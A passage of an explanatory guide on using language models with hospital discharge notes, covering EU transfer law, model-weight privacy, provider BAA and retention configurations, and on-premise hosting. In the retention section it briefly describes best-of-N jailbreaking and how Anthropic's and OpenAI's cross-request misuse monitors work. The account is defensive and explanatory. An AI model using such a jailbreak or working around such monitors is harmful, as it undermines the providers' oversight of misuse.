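Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, brought the first challenge to the third decision. He argued that the new US Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025, as Wery (2025) reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. The General Court assessed American protection as it stood when the Commission made its decision in 2023, so the ruling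 doesn't settle whether later changes in the United States matter.

One such change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb argued the same day that the framework can't stand without an independent FTC. The EU's treaties require independent oversight of data protection, a country with an adequacy decision must offer essentially equivalent protection, and the European Commission's decision refers to the FTC 259 times. noyb adds that the Review Court's independence rests only on an executive order, which the president can change. Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way.

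The EDPB also asked the Commission for a review in July. It pointed out in its letter that the decision expressly relies on a rule that lets a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Officials from both governments replied at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments. He added that a complaint reaches the FTC only after the company, an independent complaints body and arbitration have failed to resolve it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and did not affect standard contractual clauses. She said the matter was under "ongoing assessment".

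Greenstein's reply doesn't fully answer noyb. The FTC may keep all its powers, but its members might hesitate to use them against a company the president favours. Klingvall's point about the clauses is stronger, since the clauses rely on other institutions for oversight and enforcement. But they also depend on American surveillance safeguards, including the Review Court. If judges accepted noyb's argument about that court, a hospital that had switched to the clauses could face legal problems too.

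Duball reported that the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal as of 19 November 2026. Schrems had said in the summer that he was preparing a new case but had not filed it. An adequacy decision remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the court annuls it, so noyb's claim that the framework has "just collapsed" is premature. Still, Schrems has won twice before, and Rath (2026), in *Datentransfers in die USA*, advises European companies to start thinking about alternatives now.

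The Porto hospital can use the framework today and sign standard contractual clauses as a fallback. If the framework were no longer valid, a German hospital could not rely on the clauses alone to have a model in the United States process its notes. A 2024 German law allows cloud services to process patients' health data outside Europe only in countries with an adequacy decision. Losing the framework would not affect the open-weight model in the hospital's own data centre.

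### Records with codes instead of names

Hospitals often replace each patient's name in their records with a code and keep the key that links the two. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. It has long been unclear whether such records are still personal data for a company that receives them without the key.

The Court of Justice addressed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. People complained that the agency had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed, and the agency went to court.

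The judges held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that can't undo the coding and has no other reasonable means of identifying the people. But it remained personal data for the agency, which held the key. The agency therefore had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the separate regulation for EU bodies, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

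If the Porto hospital codes its 500 notes and sends them to the hosted model, it still needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, and it must tell patients about the provider. The provider might argue that it receives no personal data and so has no duties as a processor. That is more convincing for a table of blood results than for discharge notes, where a job, a rare illness and a date of admission could together identify someone. The ruling also leaves it unclear whether the hospital may skip the processor contract and the transfer rules when the recipient can't identify anyone. A cautious hospital would keep both, because otherwise it would have to prove that an AI company with access to the internet couldn't identify the patients.

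The EU may change these rules, but the proposals are not yet law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would have narrowed the definition of personal data and, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), taken pseudonymised data out of the GDPR's scope. Member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the current definition but add rules on pseudonymisation. White reports that they would also add safeguards under which developers could train AI models on sensitive data. Final negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

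### Personal data inside the model

A downloaded model file may itself contain personal data. Developers train language models on text that is often about real people, and researchers have sometimes got models to reproduce parts of it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) considers when personal data in a model brings the model under the GDPR.

According to the EDPB, training can leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's weights, in a mathematical form from which someone could recover it. A model is therefore not always anonymous, even though it consists only of numbers. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in the training set, and very unlikely that ordinary prompts would produce such data, even by accident. Regulators have to decide this case by case. A model built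 to reveal personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never count as anonymous.

The EDPB holds that the form in which a model stores personal data doesn't matter if someone can get the data back out. In July 2024, five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued that language models store no personal data, because they break text into fragments and keep only statistical relations between them. On that view, a hospital that stores a model isn't processing anyone's data until it enters a prompt. The EDPB's view is more persuasive, although it can be hard to show how much data is recoverable from a given model.

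The opinion matters to the Porto hospital because the developer may have trained the model unlawfully. If the model isn't anonymous, the hospital is processing whatever personal data the weights contain. The EDPB then expects the hospital to make an "appropriate assessment" of how the developer obtained that data. In an extreme case, a regulator can order a developer to erase the model.

Before using downloaded weights, the engineer should find out:

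- what the developer has published about the sources of its training data;
- whether a regulator or court has found that the training broke the GDPR, or whether any of the data came from a breach;
- whether the developer claims that the model is anonymous, and what tests support the claim;
- whether anyone has since trained the model further on patient records.

The EDPB says the depth of this check can vary with the risk to the people in the training data. A model that summarises notes for a few doctors presumably needs less investigation than a public chatbot. The GDPR requires the hospital to be able to demonstrate compliance, so it should keep a record of what it found. A developer's unsupported statement that its model is anonymous isn't enough. Regulators may take into account the declaration of conformity that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but it isn't conclusive.

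These questions apply to hosted models too, but the provider runs those models and may have filters that keep personal data out of answers. When an organisation using a model relies on legitimate interests, the EDPB counts filters that the organisation can't get around in its favour. A hospital that downloads weights usually gets no such filters, or can switch them off, so it may have to add its own.

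If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the weights, and unlawful training should not affect the hospital's use of them. The GDPR still applies to every discharge note the hospital enters. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own notes, it becomes the developer and has to check whether the new weights contain its patients' data.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. But under Article 3, the GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, even if the services are free.

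In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to consider removing it from their German app stores. Kamp objected that DeepSeek sent users' data to China. The EU has no adequacy decision for China, and DeepSeek had not shown that the data would have equivalent protection there.

As with the American rule on bulk data, neither objection prevents the Porto hospital from running DeepSeek's weights on its own server. The EDPB's question about training still applies. The Italian and Berlin measures concerned the chatbot service, so they aren't findings that DeepSeek trained its models unlawfully. But the Italian authority had also asked what data the company used for training, so the hospital should check for any later decision before relying on the weights.

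A hospital that bans "DeepSeek" without distinguishing the app from the weights may therefore rule out a model it could lawfully test. It might have other reasons to exclude the model, such as concern about its behaviour, but these are unrelated to the transfer rules.

### Licences that exclude Europeans

Sometimes the obstacle is the developer's licence. Meta does not grant the rights in its Llama 4 licence to individuals who live in the EU or companies based there. The exclusion began with the Llama 3.2 models that can read images, and it covers every Llama 4 model because they all can. Text-only models such as Llama 3.3 remain available. The exclusion doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the restricted models, so a European hospital might use a supplier's software built on Llama 4 even if it can't download the weights itself.

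Meta explained the policy to the news site Axios in July 2024, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's concern was training models on Europeans' data under the GDPR. The Chinese company Tencent also excludes the EU, along with the United Kingdom and South Korea, in its licences for several Hunyuan models. It gives no reason in the licences.

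Privacy law can therefore limit which local models a European hospital can use, even when no patient data leaves the building. The GDPR may allow the engineer in Porto to run Llama 4 on the notes, but the engineer may still have no right to use the weights.

### Taking the model to the data

The Porto hospital already holds its 500 notes, but a researcher who wants to test models on records from many hospitals will face a different system, the European Health Data Space. The EU regulation creating it entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research and other "secondary" uses apply from March 2029. The rules for some kinds of data, including genomic data, apply from 2031.

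The researcher will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms. If the body approves, it will provide the records in anonymised form, or with codes in place of identifying details if the researcher shows that anonymised data would not be enough. The records will stay in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that logs activity and admits only the people named in the permit. The researcher will be able to take out only non-personal data, such as a table of scores. Findata, Finland's permit authority, already runs a similar system.

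The researcher could not send coded notes from the secure environment to an outside API, even if the provider had signed every contract the GDPR requires. Instead, the model would have to run inside the environment. That is fairly simple for open-weight models if the environment has enough graphics processors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models would have to run there under their provider's control, perhaps through a cloud company that hosts both the environment and the model.

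Taking a model back out of the environment could also be difficult, as it is with NIH's genomic data. If the researcher fine-tunes an open-weight model on coded notes, the new weights may contain personal data by the EDPB's reasoning, in which case the researcher can't take them out.

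## Vetting a hosted commercial model

Suppose the American hospital has decided to send its 500 discharge notes to a hosted model under a BAA. It can't approve "Claude" or "ChatGPT" as a whole, because a provider's BAA covers only some ways of using a model. Anthropic's BAA applies if the engineer sends a note to Claude Fable 5.2 through an API account set up for HIPAA, but it may not apply if the engineer uses an ordinary API account.

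The hospital therefore has to approve a specific combination of model, product, endpoint, retention setting and region. The engineer should check them in this order, because each answer limits the options for the next:

1. Model: which exact version does the hospital want, and does the provider attach special conditions to it?
2. Product: will staff reach the model through a chat window, a coding assistant, an API or a cloud company such as Amazon?
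3. Endpoint: which address within the API will receive the notes, and which extra tools, such as web search, will the model have?
4. Retention setting: what will the provider store, for how long, and who can read it?
5. Region: where will the provider store the notes, and where will the model process them?

The hospital might approve Claude Fable 5.2 through the HIPAA-ready API, with no extra tools, 30-day retention and processing in the United States. If any of these changes, the hospital has to repeat the checks.

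### Anthropic's twelve configurations

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models as of November 2026: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Only approved partners can use the Mythos models, so a hospital would normally choose a Fable model. The 30-day retention rule applies to all six by default.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* listed twelve configurations. Four had both BAA coverage and access to Covered Models, three had only BAA coverage, and five had only access to Covered Models. The table below groups them by product, including Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks.

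| Product | BAA cover and Covered Models | BAA cover only | Covered Models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Enterprise plan | | |
| Claude Code | Enterprise plan with HIPAA configuration | Enterprise plan with ZDR; API account with ZDR | Enterprise plan with neither; API account with standard retention; Google Cloud account |
| Cowork | Enterprise plan with HIPAA configuration | | Enterprise plan without it |
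| API | HIPAA-ready account | Regular account with ZDR | Regular account with standard retention |

A customer can get BAA coverage by choosing either ZDR or a HIPAA-ready setup, in which Anthropic may store data but adds protections such as access controls and audit logs. Of the two, only the HIPAA-ready setup is compatible with the 30-day rule, so a hospital that picks ZDR can't use Fable 5.2. A hospital that opens a regular account with standard retention can use Fable 5.2 but can't send it PHI.

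The HIPAA-ready API is the obvious choice for the 500-note test, but it has drawbacks. An administrator can't turn HIPAA readiness off once it's on, and Anthropic doesn't allow HIPAA readiness and ZDR on the same API account. The BAA also doesn't cover Claude Code on a HIPAA-ready account. If the hospital's programmers want to use Claude Code with ZDR, the hospital needs a second account.

Coverage also depends on when the customer accepted the BAA. Anthropic covers chat only under versions accepted after 2 December 2025, and several API features, including web search, only under versions accepted after 1 April 2026. A hospital that signed earlier may need to accept a newer version.

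Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether its business associate agreement (BAA) covers a regular API account with zero data retention (ZDR). A table lists this setup as covered, but according to an accompanying note, ZDR can substitute for a HIPAA-ready configuration only for Claude Code. A hospital that plans to use this setup should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the BAA applies.

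### Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many hospitals already rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and prefer to use Claude through them. The exact service then determines which company processes the notes, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains.

| Service | Company that processes the notes | BAA the hospital would need |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
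| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic offers no HIPAA readiness here |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic does not list this service as HIPAA-ready |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Google's |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's, with HIPAA settings on the Azure subscription |

Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS are easy to confuse because both offer Claude and appear on an Amazon bill. A hospital can't get HIPAA readiness on Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock, Amazon processes the notes, so Anthropic's BAA doesn't apply and the hospital has to check which services and features Amazon's BAA covers.

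With Foundry, by contrast, the hospital buys the service from Microsoft, but Anthropic processes the notes and offers the BAA. Anthropic states in a footnote that its BAA doesn't apply to services bought through another cloud company, but elsewhere it lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry as covered. The footnote may refer only to Claude Code, which the BAA excludes on all three companies' clouds. A hospital that plans to use Foundry should confirm that the BAA applies before it sends any notes.

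### OpenAI's endpoint lists

OpenAI publishes one list of endpoints that can receive protected health information under its business associate agreement and a separate list of endpoints that work with zero data retention. A hospital needs to check both lists, because some endpoints are on only one.

OpenAI uses 30-day logs to check for misuse. It can also store "application state", which is the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's text out of the logs. Zero Data Retention does the same and also prevents storage of application state, but only on eligible endpoints.

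The following table compares some endpoints on OpenAI's HIPAA list of January 2026 with its current ZDR list.

| Endpoint | What it does | On the HIPAA list? | Eligible for ZDR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /v1/responses | Answers ordinary requests | Yes | Yes |
| /v1/embeddings | Turns text into numbers, mainly for search | Yes | Yes |
| /v1/batches | Handles many requests together | Yes | No |
| /v1/files | Stores uploaded files | Yes | No |
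| /v1/fine_tuning/jobs | Trains a model further | Yes | No |
| /v1/evals | Tests models on OpenAI's servers | No | No |

With a business associate agreement and the right account settings, the hospital could upload a file of 500 notes and run them as a batch. OpenAI would store the file until someone deleted it, even if the account had "zero data retention". HIPAA may allow this, but it would surprise a privacy officer who had approved the account because of that name.

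OpenAI built /v1/evals for testing models, but the endpoint isn't on the January HIPAA list, and it stores data until the customer deletes it. The list may be out of date, because OpenAI has since declared at least one newer endpoint, /v1/decisions, eligible for HIPAA use. Still, the engineer should keep PHI out of /v1/evals unless OpenAI confirms that its BAA covers it.

The engineer can do without /v1/evals. A short program can send each note to /v1/responses and save the summaries on the hospital's own server, where the two doctors can grade them. The hospital would have to build its own scoring and record-keeping. De-identified notes could still go to /v1/evals.

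### What zero retention leaves behind

Even on an eligible endpoint, ZDR has exceptions. OpenAI may keep an encrypted, partly processed form of the text on its graphics processors for up to 24 hours so that it can answer repeated prompts faster. It also uses a classifier to scan images for child sexual abuse material and keeps flagged images for manual review. A dermatology clinic that sends photographs of children's rashes should consider the risk that the classifier flags one by mistake and OpenAI keeps it.

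Anthropic has exceptions too. If its automated systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years, even if the customer has ZDR or a HIPAA-ready account. Under ZDR, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, though not the text itself.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers with advance written notice. Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that text. A hospital with a BAA could still send PHI to eligible endpoints, but it might have promised its patients or its ethics board that the provider would not store the notes. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand who will read such a notice and whether to stop the test if one arrives.

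### The dispute over 30-day retention

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule on 9 June 2026 for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability. The rule changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It mainly affected business customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic argued in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. A filter that checks each request separately and then discards it can't detect the series. It also can't detect an attack that a hacker spreads across several sessions or accounts.

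Anthropic also limited who could read the stored text. Employees could open a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using software that prevented copying, and a log recorded each time they opened one.

Many customers still objected. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser, whose company works closely with Anthropic, who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Some executives feared that AI companies would learn their trade secrets, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business data. Companies began to look at open-weight models they could run themselves, though these take more work and are sometimes weaker.

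Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific objections from customers in regulated industries. These customers said that if another company held their data, they would have to notify their own clients and change contracts. Some also had to follow rules about who may read certain documents, such as drug-safety reports, and their own staff already had the necessary training and clearance. The same objections would apply to many hospitals.

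Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. It wrote in an August risk report that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one (quoted by Axios in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while letting customers keep zero data retention (ZDR). It began rolling the system out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. That system entered public beta in late November, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

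In the meantime, Anthropic has offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their own internal applications. It contacts these customers directly, but others can apply. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer, so a hospital could use it for a 500-note test, but it would be risky to build a permanent service on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that they need to examine multiple requests together to catch some attacks. They disagreed about who should hold the text of those requests in the meantime, but Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

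A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge notes could still be linked to a cyberattack. A thief who stole the hospital's API key could use it for an attack, and the traffic would appear to come from the hospital. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use stolen customer credentials in this way. Monitoring over time could therefore protect the hospital as well as the thief's other victims.

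### How the new safeguards work

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's usual filters check each request as it arrives. The prompt and answer are then stored in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

Automated systems then scan recent traffic in that storage for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security staff can look up the original text and decide what to do. Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it on Google-managed deployments. The system doesn't yet work on Microsoft Foundry.

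Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but the customer pays for storage and for moving data in and out of it. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. A hospital should check that all three are on, because keeping the notes in its own storage doesn't determine who may review them.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works in much the same way. With ZDR, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can act against an account based on that information. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can choose to share the relevant text in an appeal.

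OpenAI also offers Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, under which it stores the text in encrypted form and its staff can't review it unless the law requires them to. This setting works with fewer endpoints than ZDR. It excludes /v1/embeddings, for instance, so a hospital that OpenAI moved to this setting might have to rebuild a search tool that relies on that endpoint.

In both systems, the provider's software has to read the notes to look for patterns, and the customer has to keep a copy. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) criticised Anthropic's plan before the company announced it, arguing that moving a mandatory copy is different from not having one. For a hospital, the copy is a new collection of PHI, which it has to secure, include in its risk analysis and eventually delete.

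The hospital also takes over investigating alerts. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the research firm Greyhound Research, makes this point about OpenAI's design in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He thinks the design is feasible but hard to verify. A customer can log each time the monitoring software opens its storage, but confirming what the software does with the text afterwards would be much harder.

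It is also unclear how well either system catches attacks, because the companies' announcements give no detection or false-alarm rates. False alarms could be a problem for hospitals especially, since their notes mention dangerous infections, poisons and overdoses for ordinary reasons. A hospital could count the alerts during a trial, but it couldn't easily find out which attacks the system had missed.

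A hospital should also ask whether Anthropic's business associate agreement (BAA) covers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards before relying on them for protected health information (PHI). The safeguards are in beta, and Anthropic generally excludes beta features from its BAA unless it lists them as eligible. The HIPAA-ready API with ordinary 30-day retention is less private but has clearer contractual coverage.

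### Where the provider stores and processes the notes

Region comes last because the choice depends on the model and endpoint. OpenAI offers ten regions. It can both store and process text within the region in the United States and Europe, and for a few models in the United Arab Emirates. In Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it offers only in-region storage.

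A London hospital could therefore select the United Kingdom and still have its notes leave the country whenever a model reads them. OpenAI may also store text temporarily outside these seven regions while it handles a request. If the hospital's policy requires processing in the UK, this option doesn't meet it.

The Porto hospital can have its data stored and processed in Europe, although OpenAI may still handle billing and usage data elsewhere. As with Microsoft's European servers, this reduces transfers, but the provider is still subject to American courts. OpenAI also requires customers in Europe to have zero data retention (ZDR) or another approved retention setting, so the hospital needs that approval first.

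The choice of region can also rule out particular models. OpenAI supports GPT-6.1 Sol only in its American and European regions, so the London hospital couldn't use it with British storage.

OpenAI charges 10% more for regional service on models released since 5 March 2026. That would add $20 to a $200 test and $10,000 to a $100,000 annual service bill. The surcharge is unlikely to stop a test, but it could matter when the hospital compares the long-term cost with that of a local model.

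Anthropic lets customers choose where a model runs with a setting on each request. The setting works with both ZDR and HIPAA-ready accounts.

### A private gateway

Hospitals can't reasonably expect every doctor to make these checks, so some build a gateway, an internal website or API between their staff and the hosted models. A doctor logs in with a hospital account and pastes in a note. The gateway sends the note to an approved model with fixed settings for retention and region, and the hospital keeps its own record of who sent what.

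NYU Langone Health in New York set up a gateway of this kind with a private version of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Malhotra, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Health system-wide access to generative artificial intelligence*, in the medical informatics journal JAMIA. More than 1,000 people applied for access within six months, and they used it for tasks such as writing, summarising and analysing data. Staff struggled with learning to write good prompts and with limits on text length. The study tracked use and surveyed staff, so it shows demand for the service but not whether the summaries were accurate or whether staff stopped using personal chatbots.

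A gateway saves an engineer testing models a lot of legal work, because the hospital has already approved the route. But it limits the test to the models the gateway offers. If the hospital adds new models only twice a year, the engineer may have to wait months to try the latest one.

Using a gateway can also violate a provider's conditions. Anthropic's BAA covers Claude Code on a computer only when the program connects directly to Anthropic. If the hospital routes Claude Code through its own gateway for safety, the program still works, but it runs without the HIPAA configuration and the BAA no longer covers it.

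### Mistakes and how to spot them

The most dangerous mistakes produce no error message. Anthropic's API rejects most requests that use an excluded feature if they come from a HIPAA-ready account, but not if they come from an account with ZDR. If the engineer submits the 500 notes as a batch from a ZDR account, the job runs normally and Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days.

Fixing an API error can remove a hospital's BAA cover. If the engineer tries to use Fable 5.2 from a regular API account with ZDR, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error saying that the organisation or workspace "must have data retention enabled". An administrator can turn on standard retention for that workspace in a few clicks, and the request then succeeds, but the new configuration has no BAA cover. The correct solution is to use a HIPAA-ready account.

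Web search can leak part of a note even when the model is approved. If the engineer asks for likely causes of Mrs Keller's cough, a model with live search might look up "former mayor Millbrook heart failure Fresno cough" and send identifying details outside the service. OpenAI's BAA excludes live web search for its API, but it can cover a version that uses only stored web pages if the project has ZDR. Anthropic's BAA covers its ordinary web search but excludes the tool that fetches whole web pages.

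| Mistake | What happens | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Using OpenAI's preview search tool | It searches the live web even if the engineer has turned live access off | The tool's name, web_search_preview, in the request |
| Leaving out OpenAI's regional address in a project with no fixed region | OpenAI may process the note anywhere | Requests to api.openai.com instead of eu.api.openai.com |
| Using Claude Code inside an editor such as VS Code | The program works, but the BAA doesn't cover it | The list of installed editor extensions |
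| Connecting Claude to a service such as Google Drive | Anthropic's BAA doesn't cover data that goes to the other company | The list of connectors in the account settings |
| Putting patient details in a template for the model's answers | Anthropic stores the template for up to 24 hours with weaker protection | Names or record numbers in the template |

Before using real notes, the engineer can send an invented one through the exact setup planned for the test. The hospital's logs will show the model, address and tools that the request used, and any error will reveal a blocked feature. The trial can't show what the provider stores afterwards, so the hospital has to rely on the contract and the provider's audit reports for that.

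## Running an open-weight model on the institution's own machines

The engineer's second model is open-weight and runs on the hospital's own server, so there is no BAA to read and no retention setting to choose. The hospital has to do the provider's work itself, which includes buying enough memory, securing the software, deleting old chats and keeping the service running.

University Hospital Bonn in Germany installed DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, on its own machines and tested it with 22 radiologists for a week in July 2025 (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026, *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*). The hospital now runs the system as a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees, who may enter patient data without removing names.

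### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. To answer at a useful speed, a server should hold all of them in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). Bonn's server has eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total. Because a byte has eight bits, the engineer can work out the space the weights need as follows:

> weights in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

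At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, DeepSeek-R1 needs 671 × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,342 GB, more than twice what Bonn has. At 8 bits it needs 671 GB, still 31 GB too much. Bonn therefore used a version compressed by quantization, which rounds each parameter so that it takes up fewer bits. Bonn's method usually stores four bits per parameter, which would reduce the weights to about 336 GB.

That would leave about 304 GB for working memory, where the server stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) while the model processes a note. Longer notes and more simultaneous users require more of this memory.

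| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |

By the same sum, Qwen3 30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs 15 GB for its weights at four bits. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's total memory use when it read whole patient records. This ranged from 15.9 to 20.5 GB depending on the question, so the model would fit on a single 24 GB desktop GPU. One team in the ArchEHR-QA 2026 competition, which sets questions about patients' records, ran its whole system on a laptop with 48 GB of memory (*sebis at ArchEHR-QA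 2026*, 2026).

The formula gives only a minimum, and a model's name can understate its size. Llama 4 Scout 17B has about 109 billion parameters, all of which have to be in memory. The "17B" refers only to the parameters it uses for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes 218 GB, and it didn't fit on the Finnish team's two 80 GB GPUs.

The software used to run a model affects its memory use too. The weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b should need at most 40 GB, but the model also exceeded the Finnish team's 160 GB. Researchers at Stanford ran the same model on a single GPU. Much of the difference is probably because they used vLLM, which is designed to use memory efficiently, while the Finnish team used a more general library.

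Old hardware can also increase the memory a model needs. Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland had three GPUs with 72 GB in total, enough for a 24-billion-parameter model at 16 bits (48 GB). But the GPUs couldn't handle the 16-bit format that some models used, so the software expanded those models' weights to 32 bits. A 24-billion-parameter model would then need 96 GB. The hospital had to keep part of the model in the server's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

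#### What compression does to accuracy

Saukkoriipi and colleagues also tested whether compression makes models worse. They asked 14 open-weight models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients screened or treated for breast cancer. The questions had short answers, such as which breast the tumour was in or whether the patient had received drugs before surgery. An oncologist had already answered them.

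| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits | Most memory used at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 91.1% | 85.3% | 10.0 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 72.6% | 13.0 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7% | 92.5% | 36.0 GB |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 94.1% | 20.5 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% | 92.1% | 53.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 94.8% | 81.3% | 53.6 GB |

Qwen3 30B lost one percentage point at four bits, while the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost more than 13. At eight bits, Llama 3.1 70B fell to 65.1% and the DeepSeek model to 11.2%, even though eight bits preserve more detail than four. Most of the smaller models were almost unaffected. Saukkoriipi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on both the model and the compression method.

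A hospital therefore can't assume that a developer's published scores apply to the compressed copy on its own server. The Finnish results don't show how much accuracy Bonn lost, because Bonn used a different compression method and a much larger model. The engineer should run the 500 notes through the exact compressed version that doctors would use.

### Why a local server isn't automatically secure

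Local hosting keeps notes away from an AI company, but the notes can still leak. Nowak and colleagues stress that the hospital's server creates new collections of patient data and runs a lot of third-party software.

The first risk is stored chats. When a radiologist pastes a report into Bonn's chat page, the server can save the prompt, the answer and a log of the request. Within weeks it may hold details of thousands of patients. An administrator with too much access or someone who stole a doctor's password could read them.

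The software supply chain is another risk. Bonn's service combines several free programs, including vLLM to run the model, Open WebUI for the chat page and Nginx to direct traffic. Each relies on smaller packages from other developers. If an attacker added malicious code to any of this software, that code could copy prompts to an outside computer. A downloaded model can also be dangerous, because some weight file formats can contain code that runs when the server loads the file.

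Ordinary mistakes can be just as harmful. An engineer might open the firewall to download an update and forget to close it, or expose the chat page to the internet.

Bonn's design assumes that an attacker may already control part of the software, and it tries to stop data from getting out. It works as follows:

- Staff can reach the chat page only from the hospital's network or through its secure remote connection.
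- The chat software and the model run on an internal network that has no route to the internet.
- If these programs need another hospital system, such as the one that checks passwords, the firewall lets them contact only that system's specific address.
- Automated tests try to reach public websites from inside the system and check that every attempt fails.
- A monitor watches for unexpected outside connections. If one becomes possible, it shuts the programs down.

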